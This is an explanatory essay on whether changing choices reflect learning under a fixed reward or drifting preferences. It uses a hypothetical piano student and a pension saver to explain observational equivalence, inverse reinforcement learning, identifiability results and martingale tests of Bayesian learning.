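# Telling a learning agent apart from one whose values are changing

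## Two reasons why choices change

People, animals and machines all change what they choose over time. Often the agent, meaning whatever does the choosing, still wants the same things but has learned more about how to get them. At other times the agent has come to want something else. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers all try to work out what agents want from what they do, and all find it difficult because the same series of choices can have either cause.

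### A piano student

A hypothetical piano student, Nadia, practises with a software assistant. At each session, the assistant offers her two short studies, one easy and one hard, and records which she chooses. In September, she chooses the hard study about eight times in ten. By February, she chooses it fewer than three times in ten. From March, the assistant will choose for her.

On one account, Nadia's preferences haven't changed. She likes to end a session able to play something difficult, but she would rather play an easy piece well than a hard one badly. In September she thought she could usually learn a hard study within the hour. Most of the time she couldn't, and by February she had a accurate idea of her chances, so she chose easier pieces. On the other account, she judged her chances correctly from the start and can still learn hard studies on most days, but she has stopped caring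 about difficulty and now plays to unwind after work. The log is the same either way because it records only her picks, not how the sessions went.

Prototypes of this kind of software exist. *Optimizing piano practice with a utility-based scaffold* (2021) describes a system that picks a learner's next practice mode based on her skill level and how much she stands to gain from it. In *Generating Piano Practice Policy with a Gaussian Process* (2024), a teacher chose pieces for six novices, looking for ones that were suitable and "preferably a bit challenging". The researchers scored each stretch of practice by how much errors dropped between the start and the end. Scoring practice this way takes the student's aim as given, but Nadia's aim is in doubt.

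### Reward, knowledge and policy

A *reward* is a numerical measure of how much an agent wants each outcome. Machine-learning researchers use that word; economists say *utility*. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's probability of each action in each situation. *Beliefs* are the probabilities the agent attaches to how things are or how they will turn out, and *skill* is what it can in fact bring about when it tries. Beliefs and skill can come apart, as they do for a student who plays better than she thinks. Put the two together under the heading of knowledge, K, and the policy at time t is

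π_t = F(R_t, K_t)

where R is the reward and F is the way the agent turns what it wants and knows into choices. Hold R still and let K move, and the result is *learning under a fixed reward*: π_t = F(R, K_t). Hold K still and let R move, and it is *reward drift*: π_t = F(R_t, K). Real people probably do some of both.

A common choice for F is the Boltzmann rule, under which an agent usually takes the option with the higher expected reward and errs more often when the options are close. With two options, the probability of picking the hard study is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_hard − U_easy))), where each U is an expected reward and β says how reliably the agent picks the better one. Give Nadia a β of 0.5, a reward of 5 for an easy piece and 0 for a hard one that falls apart. Her two histories then look like this:

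| | Believed chance that a hard study comes together | Reward if it does | Expected reward, hard study | Chance she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 82% |
| February, after learning | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 27% |
| February, after drift | 0.8 | 3.75 | 3 | 27% |

The match owes nothing to lucky numbers, as the next section proves.

Decision theorists have long distinguished *derived* preferences from *fundamental* ones. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) illustrates the difference with two lottery tickets. Someone who is indifferent between them learns that the left-hand one has won, and immediately prefers it. That preference is derived because it follows from a standing wish to win and a new fact. A fundamental preference rests on no other preference, and reward drift is a change in fundamental preferences.

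News can cause drift as well as learning. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, an outgoing person receives a letter about the death of someone close and loses all interest in company. The letter changed what the person wants, but nothing in it bears on whether parties are enjoyable. Beliefs can also change without news. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, allows separately for changes in an agent's information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires. If Nadia's confidence had fallen from 0.8 to 0.3 for no reason, her February figures would match the row marked "after learning", even though she had learned nothing.

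How much to include in K is partly the modeller's choice. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) describe a learner by a function that produces a policy from internal parameters and a rule that updates those parameters after each attempt. They note that this technically permits any change of policy, so they consider only "reasonable" learning algorithms. Without that restriction, every possible log would be compatible with the claim that the agent learned.

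Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead make the reward depend on a changing "cognitive state" that may include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They do not think a change of belief should generally count as a change of reward, but they use this broad category because existing techniques for learning rewards from human feedback cannot distinguish between beliefs, moods and preferences.

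### What there is to learn

Some learning is about how the world works. Nadia may find out that a hard study takes three sessions to master rather than one, or that her examiners give no credit for difficulty. Giles and Chan give two cases from machine learning in which people learn but their goals stay the same: a person steering a robot gets better as she learns how it moves, and a person labelling images may not fully understand the instructions until she has worked through more examples.

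Gaining skill changes what an hour of effort yields. The classic treatment in economics is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), which takes up Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker model this with a constant taste. The listener wants music *appreciation*, which she produces from listening time and a stock of "music capital" that past listening has built up. As the stock grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, so she consumes more of it, which looks to an observer like a growing love of music.

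Growing skill often leads a piano student to choose harder pieces, but it can also lead her to choose easier ones. If Nadia has learned to play a simple melody expressively, an easy piece now gives her more of what she has always wanted from the piano, while a hard piece gives her only as much as it did before.

The remaining kind, *taste discovery*, is learning how much one likes something that one's fixed reward already covers. In Giles and Chan's example, a listener may not know how much she enjoys a genre until she has tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a person trying out different arrangements of a desk to see what works, and models her as a player facing a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The payouts stand for her enjoyment and stay fixed, while her choices change with her estimates of them.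 Taste discovery is the hardest kind of learning to tell from drift, because the person herself may describe it as drift. Nadia might say that she has gone off hard studies when she had never played one before September and has now found out that she doesn't much like them.

Stigler and Becker hoped that explanations of this sort could account for all widespread or persistent behaviour, so that economists would never need to appeal to a change of taste. They admitted that this thesis cannot be proved directly, but defended it as useful because people who say "tastes changed" stop looking for causes.

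That is sound advice for a researcher, but it does not show that tastes stay fixed. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. They find it unsatisfying to say that he only gained information from the crash. Strohmaier and Messerli add that heroin acts on the nervous system, which is where preferences reside if they are mental states at all, so it would be surprising if it changed none of them. A modeller can still treat tastes as fixed by positing more hidden goods for people to want, but at some point those additions are as arbitrary as the taste changes they replace. Drift is therefore a possible explanation, and each case has to be argued.

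### Changes with some other cause

Some changes in a log, such as those caused by noise, involve neither learning nor drift. A student who chooses easy and hard pieces with equal probability will choose the easy piece in all five of a week's sessions about 3 per cent of the time. Among a thousand such students, about thirty will therefore seem to have given up on hard pieces in any given week.

Circumstances also change. Suppose Nadia's new job leaves her twenty minutes a day at the piano. She may still have the same policy of playing hard studies on long evenings and easy ones on short evenings, but now all her evenings are short. Whether this counts as a change in what she wants depends on what the analyst includes in the situation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists hunger and arousal among the sources of preference change, since they reliably alter how impatient people are and how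 they weigh risks. Carroll and colleagues would rather not say that a person's reward has changed because she doesn't want breakfast right after eating breakfast. Their usage is more convenient when the temporary state is easy to observe, because the analyst can then treat hunger as part of the situation and leave the policy unchanged. If nobody can observe the state, its effects will look just like drift.

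Pooled data can also mislead. Suppose the assistant has a hundred users, of whom sixty are keen and choose the hard study 80 per cent of the time, while the other forty choose it 20 per cent of the time. Overall, users choose the hard study in 56 per cent of sessions. Over the winter, forty of the keen users leave for human teachers. The overall figure falls to 40 per cent, although no individual user has changed.

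### Inferring reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard technical tool for inferring what someone wants from their choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem, which Ng and Russell framed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is to find the reward that observed behaviour serves. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of using recordings of drivers merging onto a motorway to estimate how they trade speed against safety. Even in good conditions the problem has no unique answer, because many rewards fit any set of recordings, including a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good. Analysts therefore usually assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, or optimally with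 some noise, and that she does not change while they watch. Chan and colleagues call this the assumption of noisily optimal behaviour with stationary preferences, and it rules out both of Nadia's histories. An analyst who applied the method to a log with equal numbers of September and February sessions would find that she picks hard studies 54 per cent of the time and conclude that she must be close to indifferent, although she never was.

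Researchers have since relaxed the assumption in two ways. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, recover a single fixed reward from the sequence of policies an agent goes through as it improves, assuming that each update moves the policy in the direction that raises the reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes a particular update rule and a known learning rate. Other researchers let the reward change. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) explains animal behaviour by switches between several rewards, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows down a time-varying reward by preferring explanations with few switches. These methods are useful, but anyone who uses one must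 decide beforehand whether Nadia is learning or her values are drifting.

### What depends on the answer

In March the assistant has to choose a piece for Nadia. On both accounts the easy piece is the better choice, with a value of 5 compared with an expected value of 3 for the other. An assistant that cared only about the next session would not need to consider anything else.

If Nadia has been learning, she wanted the same thing in September as she does now but was mistaken about how to get it, and she might well look back on those weeks of failed studies as a waste. If her reward has drifted instead, September went fine, because she wanted difficulty then and got it.

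The two explanations also differ in how useful they make the old log. Ignoring noise, a student who takes the hard study when she puts her chances at 0.8, with an easy piece worth 5, must value success at more than 5/0.8, or 6.25. If she declines it when she puts her chances at 0.3, she must value success at less than 5/0.3, or about 16.7. Under learning, both limits apply to the same unchanging number, so the September choices still help to narrow down what Nadia wants today. Under drift, the lower limit no longer applies, and the assistant should give the September choices little weight or none.

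The analyst can safely keep the old choices only by allowing for the beliefs behind them. Giles and Chan simulated a learner finding its way around a five-by-five grid, with 25 candidate rewards, and inferred the reward using a program that treated the learner's policy as fixed. After 181 demonstrations, the program gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4 per cent, and the earliest demonstrations were the most misleading. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common habit of letting people practise before an experimenter starts recording.

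The largest practical difference is whether to teach. Suppose a few weeks of good instruction would double Nadia's chance of success with a hard study from 0.3 to 0.6. If she is learning, the study's expected reward rises to 6, more than the easy piece offers, and she goes back to the music she wanted in the first place. If her values are drifting, no amount of instruction will bring her back, because even if she were certain to succeed, a hard study would bring her only 3.75, less than the easy piece. In that case, the helpful thing is to accept that she plays to unwind and find her pleasant things to play.

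Designers of AI assistants often decide in advance why a user's choices change. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) includes experiments with students whose preference switches, at some point between the second and seventh turns of a conversation, from direct answers to interactive help or the reverse. The assistant adapted, and did better than a version fixed on the old preference in 55 per cent of comparisons for one direction of the switch and 56 per cent for the other. Adapting was correct because the experimenters had built in a change of preference. An actual student who starts asking for direct answers may now want something different, or may have understood the topic and need only the last step.

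A wrong guess can be hard to detect because the assistant acts on it. If Nadia was learning but the assistant assumes her values have changed, it will give her easy pieces. She will get no practice at hard ones, her chances with them will stay at 0.3, and her choices will seem to confirm the assistant's guess. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides some evidence from another field for the link between practice and skill. In its logic-puzzle experiment, participants who spent more of their time solving problems without the AI showed larger gains in skill afterwards. This is an association, and solving puzzles differs from playing the piano, but it is what one would expect if skill comes from doing the difficult thing oneself.

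## Why behaviour alone can fit both explanations

Nadia's two histories produced the same choices because the Boltzmann rule, which economists call *logit* choice, depends only on the difference between the options' expected rewards. A new belief and a new reward that change this difference by the same amount will have the same effect on her choices. The same holds for any history of choices, and the proof takes only a little algebra.

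### Two accounts of one saver

Each month, a saver puts money into one of two pension funds. Fund A is ordinary, and fund B excludes oil companies. Over five years, she goes from picking B 27 per cent of the time to 73 per cent. With β set to 1, the probability that she picks B is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is B's expected reward minus A's, so d must have risen from −1 to +1.

In the explanation where her values drift, she has always expected the two funds to pay the same pension. She used to like backing the industry her father worked in, and now she would rather not, so her reward for choosing B over A has risen from −1 to +1.

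On a learning account, she cares only about the size of her pension, as she always has. By the time she retires, B will either have beaten A, which is worth +2 to her, or have fallen behind it, which is worth −2. If she thinks B has a probability p of beating A, then

d = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

At the start p was 0.25, so d was −1. She has since read some encouraging reports about B, and p has risen to 0.75, so d is now +1.

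The accounts also agree at every point in between. Whatever value d_t takes in month t on the drift account, a belief of p_t = (d_t + 2)/4 gives the same value on the learning account. If d_t leaves the range from −2 to +2, the analyst can suppose that the stakes are larger than 2. Every possible run of choices therefore has the same probability on both accounts, which makes them *observationally equivalent*. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies her prior odds by the ratio of those probabilities, which here is always 1. If she thought learning was twice as likely as drift before reading the record, she will still think so afterwards.

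The argument also works with more than two options. Let π_t(a) be the probability of option a in month t, and suppose it is never zero. Drift explains the record if the reward of each option is log π_t(a), because the Boltzmann rule then returns the observed probabilities. A fixed reward explains it if every option ends either in success, worth 0, or in failure, worth −M, and the agent believes that option a succeeds with probability 1 + log π_t(a)/M. The expected reward is again log π_t(a), and for any finite record a large enough M keeps all these probabilities between 0 and 1. So if rewards and beliefs are unrestricted, a change in either one alone can explain any such sequence of policies. In *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes* (2025), a review of a book urging economists to study changing tastes, Grüne-Yanoff makes the general point that if beliefs and desires can both change, infinitely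 many combinations of them fit every observed choice.

Requiring the saver to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule doesn't help much if nobody knows what she has read. To raise her probability that B will win from 0.25 to 0.75, she must move from odds of one to three to odds of three to one, which takes evidence nine times as likely if B is going to win as if it is going to lose. An analyst who has only her choices can always suppose that she found such evidence.

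### Ambiguity in a single fixed reward

Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is difficult even when the agent is neither learning nor changing its values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the ways of altering a reward that leave behaviour unchanged. An observer cannot distinguish the altered reward from the original using data on that behaviour, however much they collect.

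One such alteration moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. On the learning account, Nadia's expected reward of 3 for a hard study in February came from a 0.3 chance of getting 10. She would make the same choices if a hard study gave her 3 whatever the result.

Another alteration is *potential shaping*. The analyst assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to this one's. After discounting, the amount added when the agent reaches a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves. Over a long sequence of moves, only −Φ at the starting state remains. All plans that begin there change in value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

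Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless when all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. If the assistant only has to pick Nadia's next piece, it doesn't matter whether she minds failing. It does matter if the assistant is considering lessons. Lessons that doubled her chance of success would bring her back to hard studies if she gets a reward only when she succeeds, but they would gain her nothing if she gets 3 whether she succeeds or fails.

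### When the way of choosing is also unknown

So far the analyst has known how the agent turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. An analyst who knows the person's policy π perfectly must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

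Any reward R fits the policy π, because there is a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. An assistant that assumes nothing about the planner also can't guarantee low *regret*, meaning the shortfall from the best it could have done. Whatever it does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that three absurd pairs are among the simplest. Applied to Nadia, they are:

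- She wants nothing, and follows a routine that happens to produce her choices.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that describes any planner and reward needs only one more step to compute the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is close to this minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic pair is longer, because its planner would have to get the size of every human bias right. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would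 pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. These results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest description.

Even if an analyst could exclude the absurd pairs, she would still face a more troubling rival, the pair formed by reversing both the true planner and the true reward. If a person is good at getting what she wants, the reversed pair describes her as equally good at getting what she hates. The two pairs produce identical behaviour and need programs of about the same length, but they imply opposite advice for an assistant. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because the pairs match in all of them.

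The same result is also relevant to change over time. One analyst could say that Nadia always acts greedily on a reward that changes each week to match whatever she does, which explains all the change in her behaviour as value drift. Another could say that she never wants anything and that her routine changes each week, which involves no value drift. Neither account is believable, but a general preference for short descriptions gives little reason to choose between them.

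People judge what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could derive these from observation alone. Their result covers only simplicity used on its own, and they hope that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward would let an analyst infer the rest.

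### What a second environment can add

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much an analyst can recover after making a strong assumption about the planner. Their agent looks ahead, knows how each action affects what happens next, and chooses with Boltzmann-style noise. Even so, for any function v that assigns a value to each state, the reward

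f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

produces the observed policy π. Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and λ sets the amount of noise. With ten states and four actions there are forty rewards to find. The policy supplies only thirty independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so ten remain free.

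Behaviour alone can fit different rewards because a choice reflects both what an action brings now and what it leads to. If Nadia practises scales every day, she may enjoy scales, or she may dislike them and want to pass an exam in June. A student who barely cares about June, or whose exam board has dropped scales from the test, would practise them only if she enjoyed them. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different consequences for their actions, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The same mathematics applies to one agent in two environments, but the environments should differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

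This works only if the reward is the same both times. Suppose the exam board drops scales in January and Nadia stops practising them. If her reward may also have changed over Christmas, the analyst has only one policy for each of two rewards, and each reward is as uncertain as before. Cao and colleagues show that when the reward may depend on time, a version of their formula fits any sequence of policies, with a new set of free values at every step. In the example above, this adds ten unknowns each week.

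If the reward is assumed to stay the same over time, behaviour can again help identify it. When the end of the period and the reward for how things end are both known, the agent's changing policy determines the reward up to an added constant. This requires that she could reach every state and that different courses of action would divide her time among the states in sufficiently different ways. The policy is informative because it changes as the end approaches, even if the agent learns nothing. For example, a student with three days left before an exam practises differently from one with three months left.

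Once an analyst specifies what the agent knows, she can test whether a fixed reward explains its behaviour, and she may find that none does. The saver's fixed reward was impossible to refute only because her beliefs were left open. But a failed test does not establish that the agent's values drifted, because the test assumed that the agent already knew how things work, and the agent may still have been learning.

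Methods for time-varying rewards replace the assumption of a constant reward with other restrictions. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, earlier methods assumed, for example, that rewards follow a random walk or that the analyst knows how many different rewards there are. Besides its preference for few switches, the paper offers a method that builds the reward from a small number of features whose weights vary over time. Because these methods also take the agent's knowledge as given, they would record a learner's progress as changes in what she wants.

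### Keeping tastes fixed by convention

When two explanations fit equally well, researchers can agree to always use one of them. Stigler and Becker proposed something close to this when they traced changes in behaviour to prices, incomes and accumulated experience instead of tastes.

Their music listener has utility U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation is M(t, S), where t is listening time and S is her music capital, which grows with her past listening and her education.

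Stigler and Becker explain other apparent changes of taste in a similar way. An advertisement, for instance, adds to what consumers know, or think they know, about what a product will do for them. Old people change their habits less than young people do after a permanent change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

The obvious objection is that this is a convention which no choice data could refute. Nobody observes S, so if a person listens more, the analyst can say that her music capital has grown. Substituting M(t, S) into the utility function gives a function of listening time, other commodities and S, which one could just as well call a taste for listening that changes with experience. Stigler and Becker themselves note that one can restate their analysis by saying that the marginal utility of time spent on music rises with exposure.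 Grüne-Yanoff reports that David Kreps rejects Becker's model for relying too heavily on unobservable variables, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls household production functions, which describe how people turn goods and time into what they want, very difficult to determine.

Stigler and Becker reply that their approach is "more than a simple change in language" because it yields sharper predictions. They argue that explanations based on changing tastes have "endless degrees of freedom", whereas those based on prices and incomes must fit the law that people buy less of something when its price rises. In their treatment of addiction, for example, a practised listener gets more appreciation from an hour of music, so she will spend more hours on it only if she wants much more appreciation once it takes less time. Past use of heroin reduces the euphoria from each dose, so euphoria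 costs more, and a user will take more of the drug only if his demand for euphoria falls little when its price rises. It follows that a tax should reduce a harmful addiction by relatively little and a beneficial one by relatively much, a prediction that data on prices and purchases could contradict.

The reply works against anyone who lets tastes change without limit, but the predictions don't depend on fixed tastes. They come from the rule that ties music capital to past listening and education, and from the assumption that people respond to costs. Someone could instead say that the taste for listening changes, and tie it to past listening and education by the same rule. They would have the same equations and predict the same hours of listening. A theory of fixed tastes that lets hidden knowledge change without limit also predicts no more than a theory that lets tastes change freely.

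### Restrictions that break the tie

An analyst can restrict how the agent's beliefs may change. In the strictest of Bradley's three models of preference change, only new information can alter a preference, while the agent's prior beliefs and fundamental desires stay fixed. The learning account then requires the saver to have seen her nine-to-one evidence, so it fails if the analyst has everything she read about fund B and it was mostly discouraging. In Bradley's second model, prior beliefs can also change, so the learning account still fits. With many savers, the analyst can also use the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, meaning they should neither rise nor fall on average.

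Alternatively, she can restrict how rewards change, either by ruling out frequent changes or by penalizing an explanation for each change it assumes. If the saver's reward can switch only once, then a preference for B that grows slightly every month points to learning. A sudden jump is less informative, since a single decisive report could cause it as easily as a change in reward. Any such restriction needs support from outside the record, because the record would look the same if the restriction were false.

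An observer can also collect data other than ordinary choices. Skalse and colleagues compare sources of data by which rewards each leaves indistinguishable. One source is more informative than another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other does, and some others. It might be enough to ask the saver how likely she thought it was at the start that B would beat A, and how likely she thinks it is now. Her employer could instead promise to top up whichever fund does worse, so that both pay the same pension. If she believes the promise and has only been learning about returns, she now has no reason to favour either fund and will pick B half the time. If her values have drifted, she will still pick B 73 per cent of the time.

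## What learning about a fixed taste predicts and changing tastes need not

On the learning account, the saver came to favour fund B because she read encouraging reports about it. If she had been sure at the start that good news was coming, she would have thought better of B already. Among many savers who begin with her information, some should therefore move towards B and others away from it, while their average belief stays the same. Changing tastes need not balance out this way, because a whole generation can come to dislike oil companies and can even predict that it will.

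### Expected enjoyment as a martingale

The same reasoning applies to taste discovery, where the agent is uncertain about her own enjoyment. Let ũ be how much she truly and permanently enjoys something. She doesn't know ũ, so she acts on her estimate of it, u_t = E[ũ | I_t], which is its expected value given I_t, everything she knows at time t. Tomorrow she may know more and have a different estimate. But if she averages the estimates she might have tomorrow, weighting each by how likely she now thinks it is, she gets today's estimate back:

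E[u_{t+1} | I_t] = u_t

This makes her current utility a martingale.

Suppose Nadia has never played jazz. Compared with the classical pieces she knows, jazz is worth either +2 or −2 to her, and she thinks these equally likely, so her expected utility from jazz is 0. A session at the piano leaves her with a good or a bad impression, which matches her true taste 75 per cent of the time. After a good impression, her expected utility is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = +1. After a bad one, it is −1. Before the session, she thinks the two impressions equally likely, so the average of these values is 0, the same as her current expected utility.

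The condition also holds at the next session. If the first went well, the probability she assigns to a second good impression is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. A good impression would raise her expected utility to 1.6, and a bad one would return it to 0. The average is 0.625 × 1.6, or 1, the same as before that session. But a student who knows exactly how much she enjoys jazz, and enjoys it 0.1 more every month as she gets older, breaks the condition every month.

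The condition concerns expected utility, not the share of people who choose something. Suppose a thousand students each think, correctly, that they have a 55 per cent chance of liking jazz. Their expected utility is +0.2, so if they choose without error they all try it. After one session, about 525 have a good impression and expect +1.14. The other 475 expect −0.84 and go back to classical pieces. Average expected utility is still +0.2, but jazz has lost nearly half its players. An analyst with only the log might easily conclude that the students' tastes had changed.

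### How far a learner's estimates can move

Learning also limits how much an agent can change her mind in total. Suppose that Nadia's enjoyment of jazz could take any value, and that her uncertainty about it follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Each session gives her a reading of her true enjoyment plus a random error, also with a variance of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the inverses of these variances add up, so after n sessions her remaining variance is 1/(n + 1). The expected squared change in her estimate at each session equals the variance that the session removes:

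1 − 1/2 = 1/2, then 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, then 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and so on.

These changes add up to no more than 1, the variance she started with, however long she continues. Another student always knows how much she enjoys jazz, but her enjoyment follows a *random walk*, moving up or down at every session by a random step with a variance of 1/12. Her expected squared change is 1/12 at every session, so the total reaches the learner's limit of 1 after twelve sessions and keeps growing.

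A learner's steps typically shrink when every session is equally informative, but they need not otherwise. If Nadia dabbles for a year and then takes an intensive jazz course, most of the change in her estimate will come late. Changing tastes may also shift less with age. A person can also learn about a taste while it changes. If Nadia gets noisy readings of a taste that follows a random walk, her uncertainty eventually levels off, because each session removes as much of it as the drift adds. From then on, the expected squared change in her estimate equals that in her taste.

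The limit on total movement doesn't depend on bell curves. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove a general version for someone who gives a probability π to an event. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is greatest at one half and zero at certainty. Whatever kind of information arrives, and in whatever order, a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. The proof is short. Over a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out as

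(2π_t − 1)(π_t − π_{t+1})

At time t the first bracket is a known number, and the second averages zero because beliefs are a martingale.

If jazz is worth +2 or −2 to Nadia and she assigns probability π to liking it, her expected utility is 4π − 2. Squared changes in utility are therefore 16 times as large as squared changes in belief, and her initial uncertainty is 16 × 1/4, or 4. The first session moves her estimate up or down by 1, a squared change of 1, and leaves an uncertainty of 3. The second has an expected squared change of 0.6 and leaves an expected uncertainty of 2.4. The total of her squared changes can't average more than 4, however many sessions she has.

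An analyst can therefore reject Bayesian learning using one person's record. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a Bayesian starts at 50 per cent, the squared changes in their belief have at most a 5 per cent chance of adding up to more than 2.69, and they think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. On Nadia's scale, 2.69 is about 43. Each swing between +1 and −1 adds 4, so eleven such swings would exceed that limit.

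However, the analyst needs to know the range of possible values. If nothing limits how much Nadia might enjoy or hate jazz, then for any sequence of estimates, some possible source of information would make that sequence likely. Augenblick and Rabin describe an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. This would be extraordinary if the true value had to be 0 or 1, but it could be routine if every bounce carried a tiny chance of an outcome in the billions.

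It is also hard to rule out learning on the grounds that one person's estimate moved too smoothly. In another of their examples, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and he has the same small chance of making one each day. An observer who starts out 50 per cent confident that he will win, and never sees a gaffe, grows slightly more confident every day and reaches certainty without a noticeable jump. A slow, steady rise in one person's liking for something may likewise come from learning, if bad news was possible but never came. To tell this apart from a predictable change of taste, the analyst needs to observe other people who started in the same position. If they were learning, some of them should show a sharp fall in liking.

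### What ideal choice data can separate

An analyst rarely sees anyone's estimates. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, work out what learning implies for choices alone. They assume ideal data from a very large population. For every menu that can arise, the analyst knows what share of people choose each option and how that share depends on their histories, but doesn't know who they are. The options include lotteries, and a choice today can determine what is available tomorrow.

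In the most general model, each person's utility can change in any way from one period to the next, as long as her own choices don't influence it. In a narrower model, she also looks ahead and correctly anticipates how her utility might change. She then values a menu for tomorrow by what she expects to get from it once she knows what she wants. Learning about a fixed taste is a special case in which her current utility is always the expected value of the same ũ, given what she knows so far.

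One period of data cannot show whether people are learning about a fixed taste. Suppose 60 per cent of students choose jazz. Those students may enjoy jazz more than classical music, or they may still be learning which they enjoy and have had impressions that favour jazz so far. Any spread of expected utilities across a population could also be a spread of settled tastes, because learning restricts only how utilities in one period relate to those in the next.

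Following one person over time is not enough either, because unrestricted drift can explain any record, as it did the saver's. Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, show that the choices of a panel of many people can be inconsistent with even unrestricted drift, provided that people's tastes don't depend on which menus they face. In an online experiment, 2,135 people chose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. Eight per cent made choices inconsistent with any fixed utility, but Kashaev and colleagues could not reject a model in which everyone's utility may vary, which covers both learners and people whose tastes drift.

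Frick and colleagues use commitments to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Suppose a music school asks Nadia to sign up now for two terms. She can take jazz twice, classical twice, or jazz followed by classical. If she is learning about a fixed taste, she has no reason to choose the mixed plan. Whichever style she currently thinks is better, she expects next term's information still to favour it on average, so she prefers to take that style twice. But a student who expects to tire of jazz after a term will happily sign up for the mixed plan.

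Frick and colleagues call the rule that nobody chooses the mixed plan when both constant plans are available *stationary consumption preference*. They take it as an axiom and prove that forward-looking people obey it exactly when the learning model can represent their choices. The proof requires a pair of options that everyone always ranks the same way, such as more money and less money. It also assumes that people don't value variety for its own sake, since a taste for variety would be another reason to pick the mixed plan.

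A person whose choices can be represented as learning about a fixed taste may actually have a changing one. The proof compares how she ranks the options today with how she would rank them by the utility she expects tomorrow. If these rankings agree, she passes, whatever the reason. A student whose taste follows a random walk passes, because her expected taste next term is her taste now. More generally, any taste that drifts as a martingale until some final date can be interpreted as learning. If ũ is the taste she ends up with, her taste today is the expected value of ũ. Her choices are the same whether she is discovering a taste she has always had or acquiring one. She would also pass if all her enthusiasms faded in proportion, because the model can represent this as a lower weight on the future.

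Practice logs and shopping records seldom include commitments. When people choose only for the present, learning has a weaker implication, which Frick and colleagues call *consumption inertia*. Suppose some students chose jazz when classical was also available. If the school later offers only these two, at least some of those students must choose jazz again, because someone who expects jazz to be better can't be certain that she will come to think the opposite. This implication can fail when there are more than two options. A diner who doesn't know whether she likes hot or mild food may order medium to be safe. Once she finds out, she will never again order medium when all three are available. But if she turns out to like mild food, she will still choose medium when the only alternative is hot.

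*Consumption persistence* is a different pattern, in which people who chose jazz last time are at least as likely to choose it now as people who chose something else. Frick and colleagues show that this corresponds to tastes that tend to stay close to where they were. Learning doesn't always produce this pattern, which can also occur without learning. So an analyst who finds that customers tend to stick with a brand can't conclude that they are learning how much they like it.

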